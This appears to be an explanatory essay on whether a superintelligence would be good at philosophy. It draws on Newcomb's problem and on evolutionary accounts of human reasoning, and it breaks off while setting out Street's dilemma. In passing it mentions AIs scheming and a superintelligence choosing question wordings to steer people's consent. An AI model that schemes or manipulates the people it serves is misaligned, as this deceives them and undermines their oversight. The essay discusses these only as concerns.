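# Is Philosophical Competence a By-Product of General Superintelligence, or a Separate Faculty?

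## What is being asked, and what would count as being good at philosophy?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Most discussion of it concerns science, mathematics, engineering and planning, where people can usually tell whether an answer is good. Philosophers ask what makes an action right or a choice rational, whether time really passes and which beings are conscious, but they have no laboratory or agreed method of proof to settle these questions. A superintelligence might answer them better than any human simply because it is so intelligent, or it might excel at physics but be no more reliable about ethics than the assumptions it started from.

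Matthew Adelstein, a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, thinks a superintelligence might or might not be good at philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), published under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein suggests that a superintelligence may have to develop a general intelligence that finds the truth in philosophy as it does elsewhere, much as evolution gave humans a capacity for reason without selecting for true philosophical beliefs. But careful reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs consistent, in which case a thinker with the wrong starting points would still be wrong.

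### General intelligence and philosophical competence

General intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalized it as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, uses this score as its reference point. To count as superintelligent in that paper, a system would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

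A system with a high average score can still have a weak spot. Genewein and colleagues note that a real system's abilities may be jagged compared with human ones, and that progress may be jagged too. The score is also an awkward measure of philosophical ability. Each task comes with a reward function, a rule that assigns points to outcomes. Across that huge collection of tasks, one rule gives points for judging a certain action wrong and another gives points for judging it permissible. An agent can learn to earn points under either rule, but the score doesn't show which rule rewards the true answer.

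It is clearer to define superintelligence without including philosophical competence, and then ask whether a system that meets the definition would also have that competence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that Nick Bostrom's well-known definition includes superiority in "general wisdom". If wisdom includes philosophy, every superintelligence is good at philosophy by definition, and the question becomes whether anything people are likely to build would count as a superintelligence.

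Philosophical competence is the ability to reliably form accurate or well-supported beliefs on philosophical questions. Writing well about such questions is a different skill. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), thirteen language models justified their answers to moral dilemmas overwhelmingly in the terms that psychologists associate with the two highest stages of human moral development, whatever the model's size or the wording of the prompt. Most people do not talk in those terms. Some of the models also chose actions that did not match their justifications. It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues, whose proposals are summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), call this general difficulty the "facsimile problem".

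Agreement with the examiner is no better as a standard. Existing tests of moral competence focus mainly on whether models match human judgments, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts*, but those judgments can be mistaken. Bentham's Bulldog would have philosophers grade the quality of an AI's reasoning, whether or not they share its conclusions. Graders cannot ignore conclusions completely, since a bad enough one, such as that the Earth is flat, is evidence of faulty reasoning. If a second AI does the grading, someone must first establish that it is competent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this to students marking each other's homework, and proposes checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after changes that should make no moral difference. The check is useful, but a consistently wrong model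 would pass it, and somebody still has to decide which changes make no moral difference.

These troubles all arise because philosophical questions are untestable, meaning that people cannot check the answers by experiment, proof or practical success. A developer can improve an AI's mathematics by rewarding proofs that a checker accepts, but no such checker exists for theories of free will. Even forecasters get some feedback. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that nobody can grade a prediction about the distant future today, but people can grade the same forecaster's shorter-range predictions. Philosophy, and above all ethics, lacks that kind of feedback. Expert consensus might serve as a substitute if it existed, but a 2026 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports makes a strong version of the usual complaint, that every significant philosophical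 subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, with the same theories recurring.

A claim can be knowable even if it cannot be tested. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that stars go on existing after they recede beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not spring up five minutes ago already looking old. No observation could test the second belief against its rival. Yet most people would say that someone who took the five-minute hypothesis seriously was reasoning badly, so they must be relying on some standard other than experiment. Much of the dispute is about whether an AI would acquire that standard, and whether the standard works on harder questions.

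### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice, shows that people can keep disagreeing after they agree on the facts. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. The version here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, with a figure added for the predictor's accuracy.

You face two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone, or both. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time guessed what you would do. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the guess was that you would take only that box, and left it empty if the guess was that you would take both. You know all of this, and the boxes are already sealed.

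| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to treat your own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. This gives the conditional expected value of each option, the average of its payoffs weighted by how probable each is given that you choose it:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
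- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The calculation strongly favours taking one box. With these payoffs, it favours one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate.

The other method is to ask what your choice can cause. It cannot change the contents of a sealed box. Let *p* be the probability that the million is already there. Taking one box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Whatever *p* is, taking both is worth $1,000 more. Philosophers call the first method evidential decision theory and the second causal decision theory.

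Both sides understand the set-up, get the arithmetic right and agree about who gets rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), named after the one-boxers' taunt, the committed two-boxer David Lewis grants that one-boxers have their millions and two-boxers their thousands. He replies that he never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for people who choose irrationally and the two-boxers' box was already empty when they chose. Erica, a one-boxer in a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, likewise concedes that she would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was, but still thinks she chose correctly.

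Lewis concluded that one-boxers can consistently deny that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to be rewarded, whichever theory of rationality is true. He had hoped both sides could accept this claim as neutral ground. Suppose the predictor announces a new policy of leaving the million for anyone who makes the choice with the lower conditional expected value. Once you believe the announcement, that choice has the higher conditional expected value, so the story is contradictory. By the one-boxer's standard, a choice is rational because you can foresee that it will be richly rewarded. Lewis called the result "a standoff". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists offer a partial truce: it may be rational to train yourself in advance to be a one-boxer, even though taking one box remains irrational. This helps people who have time to prepare,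 but the two sides still disagree about the act itself.

An AI's score on an exam about Newcomb's problem would depend on who marked it. The *2020 PhilPapers survey results* report a large poll of professional philosophers, in which 39 percent of respondents familiar with the problem favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, the split was 73 percent to 21. The specialists may see something that the others miss, or people who find causal reasoning natural may be the ones who become decision theorists. Playing the game repeatedly would not show which explanation is right, because nobody disputes how much money each choice would win.

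### Three possible answers

If philosophical competence is a by-product of general intelligence, arising because something else was selected for, AIs should get better at philosophy as they get better at everything else, without anyone training them for it. Systems with very different origins should also tend to reach the same answers, including on problems where humans have been stuck for centuries. On Newcomb's problem, sufficiently capable systems would come to agree, and they would have an argument that persuaded people who had held the other view.

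Philosophical competence may instead be a separate faculty, which needs its own machinery, data or training and which an otherwise brilliant mind can lack. The gap between philosophy and the testable subjects would then persist or widen as AI advances, until somebody supplied what was missing. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that a mind must be conscious to understand consciousness, or feel pain to see why pain is bad. The reply is that AIs trained on human writing pick up many human judgments anyway, and current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. It is less clear whether such borrowed judgments can guide an AI through cases that no human has written about.

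The remaining possibility is that the reasoning is shared but starts from different intuitions, standards of plausibility and priors (probabilities given to hypotheses before considering the evidence). On this view, a superintelligence would be excellent at finding contradictions, drawing distinctions and working out what a theory implies, but two such systems would still reach different conclusions if they had different starting points. In Newcomb's problem, a system that started from the idea that a good choice is one you would be glad to learn you had made would take one box. A system that started from the idea that a good choice is one that brings about the best result would take both, and each could explain the other's position perfectly.

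The two answers make overlapping predictions. Agreement among today's AIs is weak evidence for the by-product answer, because developers train most of them on much the same human writing, and those shared starting points would produce agreement either way. Poor philosophy from a current system is also ambiguous, since the system could lack a separate philosophical faculty or just not be generally intelligent enough yet. The best evidence would come from systems that excel at testable work and got their intuitions from different sources.

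### Which philosophy, and what hangs on it

The answer may not be the same for every philosophical question. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in the discussion of *AI safety tax dynamics*, separates weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is reasoning well about complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test. An example is whether a planned AI, once very powerful, would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible, since waiting to find out could be disastrous. Strong competence extends to all philosophical questions, including those with no empirical answer, such as whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes (moral realism) and which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem.

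Cotton-Barratt expects AIs to have some weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence, for two reasons. Weak competence would be useful for many tasks, and developers could select for it by giving systems practice problems that require philosophical reasoning but whose answers the experimenters already know. Cotton-Barratt makes no such claim about strong competence, and the second reason would not support one, because selecting this way requires known answers.

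Carlsmith adds a distinction between the capability to do philosophy well and the disposition to do it that way and act on the result. Carlsmith thinks advanced AIs will probably have the capability by default, and worries more about the disposition. But Carlsmith has in mind the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Working out what humans would endorse partly requires understanding humans, which an AI could do very well even if the views they would endorse were false.

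People may soon rely on AIs for decisions that implicitly involve such questions. A University of Alabama at Birmingham account of recent work on testing moral competence gives the example of allocating organ transplants. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs, once they have shown, among other things, that they are not scheming, decide well when less is at stake, and have philosophical aptitude.

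Population ethics shows why aptitude is on that list. Totalism holds that the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare. Critical-level theories hold that an extra life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 5 and a trillion people each have a welfare of 1, the population's value is 1 trillion under totalism and −4 trillion under a critical-level theory, which subtracts 5 for each person. An AI that settled distant space according to the wrong theory could do enormous harm even if it carried out its plan flawlessly. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans. Like every test so far, this one has the weakness of depending on the examiners.

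A superintelligence will not always be able to leave the hard questions to humans either. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A superintelligence that wanted to respect people's autonomy would constantly have to judge which ways of influencing them were acceptable, in situations far outside ordinary human experience. Asking the people concerned might not settle the matter, because it might foresee that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no, and choosing between them would already require a view about what counts as manipulation.

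## How did humans come to be able to do philosophy?

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, did not believe it could explain the human ability to do mathematics or philosophy. He accepted that humans and apes share an ancestor and that selection shaped the human body. But selection preserves only what helps a creature survive and reproduce, and in *Darwinism* (1889) Wallace argued that some human abilities had never helped with either.

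Wallace's main example was mathematics. The Greeks' few mathematicians did not help them hold off the Persians, and the peoples who later conquered Rome had hardly any mathematics. He put a "metaphysical faculty" in the same class, the ability to think about things like space, time, cause and will. He thought it appeared suddenly wherever a society could spare some people from work and war, far too late for natural selection to have produced it.

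Wallace also based an argument on how unevenly these gifts are distributed. He reasoned that selection should keep everyone close to a common standard in traits that survival depends on, and he estimated that such traits normally vary by about a fifth above or below the average. Yet two schoolmasters told him that fewer than one pupil in a hundred had a real talent for mathematics, and he guessed that a first-rate mathematician was at least a hundred times better than an ordinary person. He concluded that the higher faculties came from a world of spirit.

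Some of Wallace's evidence was poor. He relied on travellers' stories that peoples he called savages could barely count, although he added in a footnote that some Australians could reportedly keep count to 100 when they had to. He thought this helped his case, since these people had an ability they had never had a use for. He was right that unused abilities need explaining, since children whose ancestors never did algebra can learn it at school.

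Darwin had already suggested an explanation in *The Descent of Man* (1871), a year after Wallace published an earlier version of the argument in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*. Darwin wrote that powers such as abstraction and self-consciousness may be "the incidental results" of other advanced faculties, which he attributed mainly to the long use of language. Wallace's evidence is consistent with this explanation. Even if mathematical talent never helped anyone survive, selection could have produced it along with something that did. The hundredfold differences also fit, because training produces differences that large in many learned skills.

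In biologists' terms, Darwin was describing a by-product. An adaptation is a trait that spread because one of its effects helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Haemoglobin is an adaptation because it carries oxygen in the blood. It also makes blood red, but the colour is a by-product because it never helped anyone survive. An exaptation is an old trait with a new use, a term Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced in 1982. Feathers, for instance, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. None of these labels indicates how well a trait works in its present role. For example, writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved for it, yet most people learn to read well.

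### Wei Dai's puzzle

Calling philosophical ability a by-product does not explain why humans are any good at philosophy. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), the computer scientist Wei Dai observed that human philosophy works better than evolution would lead us to expect. Foragers and early farmers gained nothing from it, and natural selection cannot prepare a species for future needs. We would therefore expect humans to have made almost no philosophical progress.

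Dai thinks the human ability to do philosophy is well above zero, and gives probability and decision theory as the example. People once had no concept of probability. They developed the idea of expected value by studying gambling, and later thinkers added degrees of belief, rules for revising them and a formula for assigning starting probabilities to every computable hypothesis. More recently, in Dai's view, people have noticed that even this set of ideas is probably wrong or incomplete.

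One might object that this is progress in mathematics, not philosophy. A commenter on the post remarked that once a philosophical question gets a definitive answer, it stops counting as philosophy and becomes mathematics or science. This relabeling makes philosophy look less successful than it is. It may also mean that philosophers have succeeded mainly on questions that proof or experiment could eventually settle. Dai's example is close to being one of those questions, and Dai says that in ethics objective truth either does not exist or is much harder to find. So the success that needs explaining may not extend to all of philosophy.

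Dai offers three explanations and admits not knowing how to tell which is right. Philosophical ability might be almost universal among possible minds, in which case the intelligent agent Dai describes as incapable of philosophy would be a rare exception. Evolution might have created the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or the ability might be rare, and humans might have it by luck.

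If the ability to do philosophy is almost universal, then minds with very different histories should have it, including intelligent animals that evolved separately from humans and AIs that never learned from human writing. This claim also needs a way of counting possible minds, which nobody has supplied. If the ability is a side effect, it should rise and fall with whatever produces it and show traces of that source's original function, such as characteristic mistakes. If humans got the ability by luck, other beings just as good at science and planning should often lack it entirely.

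Human history cannot show how common the ability to do philosophy is among intelligent species. Only beings who can do philosophy wonder why they can, so humans would find themselves able to do it even if just one intelligent species in a million could. Studying people can still show what the ability is a side effect of. If it comes from something that every good problem-solver needs, it is nearly universal among intelligent minds even though it is a side effect. If it comes from some oddity of human social life, an AI's developers have little more reason to expect it in their system than if humans had acquired it by luck.

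### Reusing the mind of a hunter

Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), traces the ability to do philosophy to practical reasoning. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it, so prey evolve speed, armour or poison, and predators evolve ways around them. Humans can think of a way around these defences within a lifetime, such as a trap or a way of cooking out a toxin, while their prey can evolve new defences only over many generations. John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the cognitive niche.

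Hunting can take a good deal of reasoning. Pinker retells an anthropologist's account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon searching for an armadillo after smoking its burrow. After they had dug several holes in the wrong places, one of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened at the surface for the noise. He then broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it along the ground to show where to dig. They found the animal with their next hole. The hunters were using what psychologists call intuitive theories, which are everyday understandings of objects, places, living things and other minds. They were also cooperating and talking, and Pinker argues that know-how, cooperation and language each made the others more valuable, so they evolved together.

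To explain how humans became able to do philosophy, Pinker adds a process called metaphorical abstraction. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that an inheritance went to Fred and that a meeting went from 3:00 to 4:00. Some of the logic of movement also applies to these other uses. If a thing moves from one place to another, it is now in the second place and was not there before. Similarly, if Michael gives Lisa a book, she owns it now and did not own it before. The same is true of force. If Rose had not forced the door, it would have stayed shut, and if she had not forced Sadie to go, Sadie would have stayed. A mind that can reason about position and force can therefore reason about the values of variables and about causes in general, and combine these ideas into more complicated ones.

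There is some evidence that people think this way and are not just repeating dead metaphors. Children say sentences they can't have heard, such as "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which treats time as space. In several experiments that Pinker cites, simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession.

Pinker's genetic evidence supports a different part of the theory. If humans evolved for the cognitive niche, genes that affect language and intelligence should show signs of selection, and he reports such signs in a few genes, including FOXP2, which is involved in speech. Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues (2018) later found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2 in a more diverse sample of people. Even if the evidence for every gene had been confirmed, it would show that selection favoured language and intelligence, but not how people came to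 use them for metaphysics.

People do abstract work badly without help, which also makes Wallace's puzzle less puzzling. Untaught physics resembles the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out, and for most of history most people had number words only for "one", "two" and "many". Pinker concludes that humans have no natural gift for science or philosophy, and reach both through education and analogies that earlier thinkers discovered. Others still think practical needs are not enough to explain human intelligence. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) argues that it seems to go far beyond what life on the savannah required. If people evolved clever talk partly to attract mates, selection would have rewarded impressive ideas whether or not they were true.

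Pinker's account would explain some of philosophy's failures as well as its successes. An analogy carries over the old subject's assumptions along with its logic. People who think of time as something that moves will wonder how fast it moves, and may be unable to tell whether the question is deep or only arises from comparing time to a river. Physicists can drop an analogy when its predictions fail, but philosophers have to work out by argument alone that one has misled them.

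### Reasoning to persuade

The ability to reason may have evolved for a social purpose. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber distinguish reasoning, in which a person has in mind both a conclusion and the grounds for accepting it, from the unconscious inferences that all animals make. They think the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince other people and to judge the arguments other people produce. The usual view is that it evolved to help individuals correct their own mistakes.

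They start from the premise that lying is easy. People need to learn from others without being cheated, so they check what they hear against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. A speaker whom nobody trusts can persuade a listener only by starting from things the listener already accepts and showing that it would be inconsistent to reject the conclusion. This lets the speaker get the message across and the listener accept a useful truth from a stranger.

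This would also explain how a specialised ability came to apply to so many subjects. According to Mercier and Sperber, people have a mental mechanism whose only function is to give them the sense that one statement supports another. Because arguments can be about anything, people can use it to reason about hunting, law or the existence of God. Mercier and Sperber call this "virtual domain generality".

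If reasoning evolved for debate, people should be one-sided when they make arguments and more careful when they judge other people's. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), adds that they should be lazy about their own arguments, since it is easier to wait for an objection than to anticipate every one. In a well-known puzzle that shows this laziness, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents and find reasons to support this, but the correct answer is 5 cents, since with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

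The theory's most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but no letter on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

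David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Nine percent of the individuals solved it, against 75 percent of the groups. Later experiments found smaller gaps, of 9 against 50 percent and 20 against 63 percent.

A group can succeed if one member sees the answer and convinces the rest. If each person has a 9 percent chance of seeing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38 percent, in a group of five and 43 percent in a group of six. The groups did much better than that, which suggests that some of them worked out together what no member would have found alone. But the 9 percent figure comes from only three students out of 32. If the true individual rate were 20 percent, the chance that at least one member sees the answer would be 67 to 74 percent, and persuasion by one good solver would explain nearly all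 of the groups' success.

Either way, discussion worked much better than solitary thought, which counts against the picture of a philosopher reaching the truth alone. Solitary thinkers tend to collect support for what they already believe. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* notes that groups can polarise, and that discussion seems to help when people disagree about the answer but share an incentive to get it right.

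Professional philosophers mostly work under those good conditions. They publish their arguments for opponents to attack, yet after more than fifty years of debate over Newcomb's problem, neither side has won. In the card task, by contrast, people who get the answer wrong can usually see why once somebody explains it. The experiment shows that argument is good for spreading answers of that kind, but not that every question has one.

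The results also fit the view that reasoning evolved to improve people's beliefs but works best when they share the work. The difference between the two views is fairly small for philosophy, because on either view people can argue about topics their ancestors never considered, and they do it better with someone to answer them.

### Problems that humans may be unable to solve

Neither theory implies that the reused machinery can handle every question. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they can never solve. Children learn grammar quickly from scattered examples, he argues, because they are born considering only a narrow range of possible grammars. A grammar outside that range would be very hard for them to learn. If scientific and philosophical thinking also depends on an inborn capacity, that capacity will make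 some theories easy to find and put others out of reach. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, and free will may be beyond humans in the same way.

Colin McGinn applied this idea to consciousness in 1989. He defines a mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and asks how anyone could discover it. Introspection reveals experiences but not the brain, while perception reveals the brain only as an object in space, and theories that explain what people perceive will never need to mention experience. McGinn argues that combining introspection and perception cannot lead people to the property that connects experience to the brain, though a differently built mind might find it obvious.

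Physicists do use concepts, such as curved spacetime, that resemble nothing anyone has seen. McGinn answers that even these develop by analogy with things people perceive, which is close to Pinker's account of where abstract ideas come from. Daniel Dennett objected instead that the animals in these comparisons cannot understand the questions they cannot answer, whereas humans can state and discuss the problem of consciousness. That is a real difference, although being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it.

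Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), gave a more specific account of why certain philosophical problems are so hard to solve. The *Summary of Chapter 4 of Robert Nozick's The Nature of Rationality* lists induction (the assumption that the future will resemble the past), the existence of other minds, the existence of an external world and the justification of reason itself. Nozick suggested that evolution built these into us as assumptions because individuals who seriously doubted them left fewer descendants, while being able to *prove* them would have brought no further advantage. This would explain why philosophers find the assumptions irresistible but can't prove them. Nozick concluded that reason's failure to solve these problems so far is unsurprising, but not that they are insoluble.

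This explains scepticism about the external world better than it explains Newcomb's problem. Our ancestors never dealt with a near-perfect predictor, so selection may not have favoured either choosing by what an action is evidence of or choosing by what it causes when the two lead to different choices. Newcomb's problem may be hard because people have too few built-in assumptions about it, or two that conflict. Whether people's built-in assumptions are true is a separate question, discussed in the debate over evolutionary debunking arguments.

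All three thinkers picture the mind as equipped for some tasks and not others, but research on general intelligence suggests that it is less specialised. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, an overlap psychologists summarise as a general factor, *g*. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed studies of animals and found results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They warned that a statistical factor needs independent tests before anyone treats it as a real ability, especially in primates. They added that specialised skills can either develop with fixed content or be learned and practised until they become automatic. An adult's ability can therefore look like a separate module even though general learning produced it.

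*The origins of human cumulative culture* likewise places human abilities at the upper end of a continuum with other species, because most abilities once thought unique to humans have now been found in other animals. This supports Darwin against Wallace, and makes it less likely that philosophy needed a separate faculty. It is much weaker evidence against Chomsky and McGinn. A general factor describes why some mice do better than others across many tasks, but not which tasks, such as algebra, are impossible for every mouse.

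### From human minds to other minds

Humans seem to have acquired philosophical ability as a by-product, and an AI might too. But a by-product depends on the mechanism behind it, and different mechanisms can do the same job. Octopus blood carries oxygen, as human blood does, but it is blue because its oxygen-carrying protein contains copper instead of iron. Similarly, an AI could match people at engineering and planning through mechanisms that might not produce philosophical ability.

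An AI could do without some of the proposed mechanisms more easily than others. To make discoveries in unfamiliar sciences, it must apply old patterns to new subjects, so it will probably have something like Pinker's metaphorical abstraction. It is less clear that it would need to give reasons to suspicious listeners. A system that learned alone, from problems with checkable answers, might become very good at them without stating an argument. But one that worked with people or learned from their writing would get plenty of practice at making arguments.

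Of the things that let humans do philosophy, the assumptions Nozick describes as built in are the least likely to arise again on their own, except for those that any successful learner would need. Every learner, for example, has to expect the future to resemble the past in some respects. But an AI with no social life might manage well without assuming that other minds exist. To persuade it that they do, a philosopher would have to supply an argument that humans have never needed, because they already assume the conclusion.

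## Can evolved reason be trusted on questions that never affected survival?

In July 1881, Charles Darwin wrote to the philosopher William Graham, who had just published a book on what science implied for religion and morals. In the letter, *To William Graham*, Darwin agreed that the universe is not the result of chance, but he confessed to a "horrid doubt" about whether such convictions were trustworthy, since the human mind had developed from the minds of lower animals. He asked whether anyone would "trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind," if a monkey has any.

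Later writers often took this as a doubt about all human beliefs. In *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, Wollen (2021) compared the letter with Darwin's other writings and found that Darwin distrusted only abstruse beliefs about metaphysics and God, and beliefs that came from intuition instead of evidence. In 1860 he had told the botanist Asa Gray that the question of God was too deep for the human intellect, and that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton.

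Philosophers now turn doubts like Darwin's into debunking arguments, which conclude that a belief is unjustified because what caused it had no connection with its truth. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, use a general form of the argument from the philosopher Guy Kahane. Its first premise is that a certain process explains the belief, and its second is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it would produce the belief whether or not it was true. If both premises hold, the belief is unjustified, but it may still be true. For example, someone who reads the time from a clock and then learns that it stopped months ago loses their reason for believing that time, even if it happens to be right. They can get a reason back by looking at another clock. Much of the debate is about whether careful reasoning can likewise give people an independent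 reason for beliefs that came from an off-track process.

### Plantinga's argument against trusting any belief

Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, extends the doubt to every belief. His target is naturalism, the view that there are no supernatural beings. The argument has three steps:

1. If naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true, the probability that human minds are reliable is low, or impossible to estimate.
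2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees that this is so, cannot rationally believe that their own mind is reliable.
3. Such a person therefore has a reason to distrust all their beliefs, including naturalism.

Plantinga supports the first step by distinguishing a belief's physical properties from its content, which is what the person believes. If people are wholly material, a belief is a structure in the brain, and its physical properties help move the muscles. Natural selection favours physical properties that cause useful behaviour. Those properties also produce the belief's content, but Plantinga sees nothing in naturalism that makes that content more likely to be true than false.

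Plantinga therefore gives each belief a one in two chance of being true. In *Against "Sensible" Naturalism* (2007), he imagines a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs and counts it as reliable if at least three quarters of them are true. He puts the probability that the creature is reliable below 10⁻⁵⁸.

The arithmetic is correct. The number of true beliefs would vary like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of about 16, so 750 is almost 16 standard deviations too high. The exact probability is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹. But nearly all the work is done by the assumption about each single belief:

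| Chance that each belief is true | Chance that at least 750 of 1,000 are true |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 70 percent | about 0.03 percent |
| 80 percent | more than 99.99 percent |

Beliefs are not independent either, since one faculty, such as eyesight, produces thousands of beliefs that tend to be right or wrong together. Plantinga allows for this. If all the creature's beliefs were true or false together, it would have at most a one in two chance of being reliable, which he thinks is still too low for it to trust itself.

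Paul Draper's *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism* (2007) disputes the one-in-two estimate. Draper imagines finding an alligator in his bathtub. A few false beliefs would save him, such as the belief that the tub contains a dangerous mermaid, but most would lead to harm, such as the belief that the tub is empty, that the alligator is gentle or that it is a rubber duck. To survive, a mind that was systematically wrong would also need its errors to stay harmless as its surroundings changed. So if beliefs affect behaviour through their content, the long survival of a species is strong evidence that its members' beliefs are mostly true.

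Plantinga answers that the bather could believe he was sitting under a tree eating mangoes, provided that his brain sent the right signals to his legs. This assumes that a belief's content can vary freely while behaviour stays the same. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's evolutionary argument*, replies that content and behaviour may be conceptually linked, so that what a belief makes someone do helps determine what the belief is about. Suppose a state of a woman's brain sends her to the river whenever she is thirsty. That is a good reason to call the state a belief that there is water in the river, rather than a belief about mangoes. If Law is right, selection for useful behaviour favours true beliefs.

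Law's reply works best for beliefs that guide action, and many philosophical beliefs guide very little. Draper discusses another of Plantinga's examples, a tribe whose members think that everything is a witch. They believe "this witch is an alligator" where other people believe "this is an alligator", and they run away just as fast. Draper points out that they still have plenty of true beliefs, such as that the thing is a dangerous animal. That is a good defence of their beliefs about animals, but they are still wrong about what everything fundamentally is, and experience with alligators will never correct that metaphysical mistake. Plantinga also has a narrower argument, quoted in *Plantinga's EAAN revisited*, that concerns only metaphysical beliefs, and it is much harder to answer by pointing to true beliefs about animals.

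### When being right helps a creature survive

Wilkins and Griffiths think it is a mistake to say that evolution selects for fitness and not for truth, because getting things right may be how a mind increases fitness. Some frogs, for example, signal to each other by waving a hind leg. Biologists can ask whether the habit spread because it is quiet or because it works where there is a lot of noise. The evidence favours the second explanation, since the habit evolved several times in species that live by fast streams. But it would make no sense to ask whether the habit spread because it works in noise or because it increases fitness, since working in noise is how it increases fitness. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its oxygen, and Wilkins and Griffiths find it hard to see what benefit other than getting things right would make up for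 that.

Selection still allows errors. Accuracy takes energy that an animal could spend on reproduction, so selection can favour a rule that is usually right over one that is nearly always right but uses more energy. An animal that ignores more false alarms will also miss more predators. Wilkins and Griffiths conclude that a well-adapted creature gets as much relevant truth as its resources allow. "Relevant" here means relevant to what the creature does, which excludes most of philosophy. Theorists have also tried to prove mathematically when selection favours accurate perception, with conflicting results.

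Wilkins and Griffiths call a link between truth and evolutionary success a Milvian bridge, after the battle in 312 that Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true. Common sense has a direct bridge, because accurate beliefs about dangers such as cliffs helped people survive. Being right about quantum mechanics didn't help our ancestors reproduce, so the bridge for science is indirect and depends on common sense. People with reliable common sense can inspect the data and arguments for a scientific claim, discover their own errors, such as optical illusions, and adopt better concepts and methods. Wilkins and Griffiths find no bridge for moral or religious beliefs.

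### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's argument is about value. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) she opposes realism, the view that some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, independently of anyone's attitudes. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must hold either that this influence had no relation to the truth about value, or that it had some relation.
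3. If it had no relation, most of our value judgments are probably mistaken.
4. If it had some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution and value are related.

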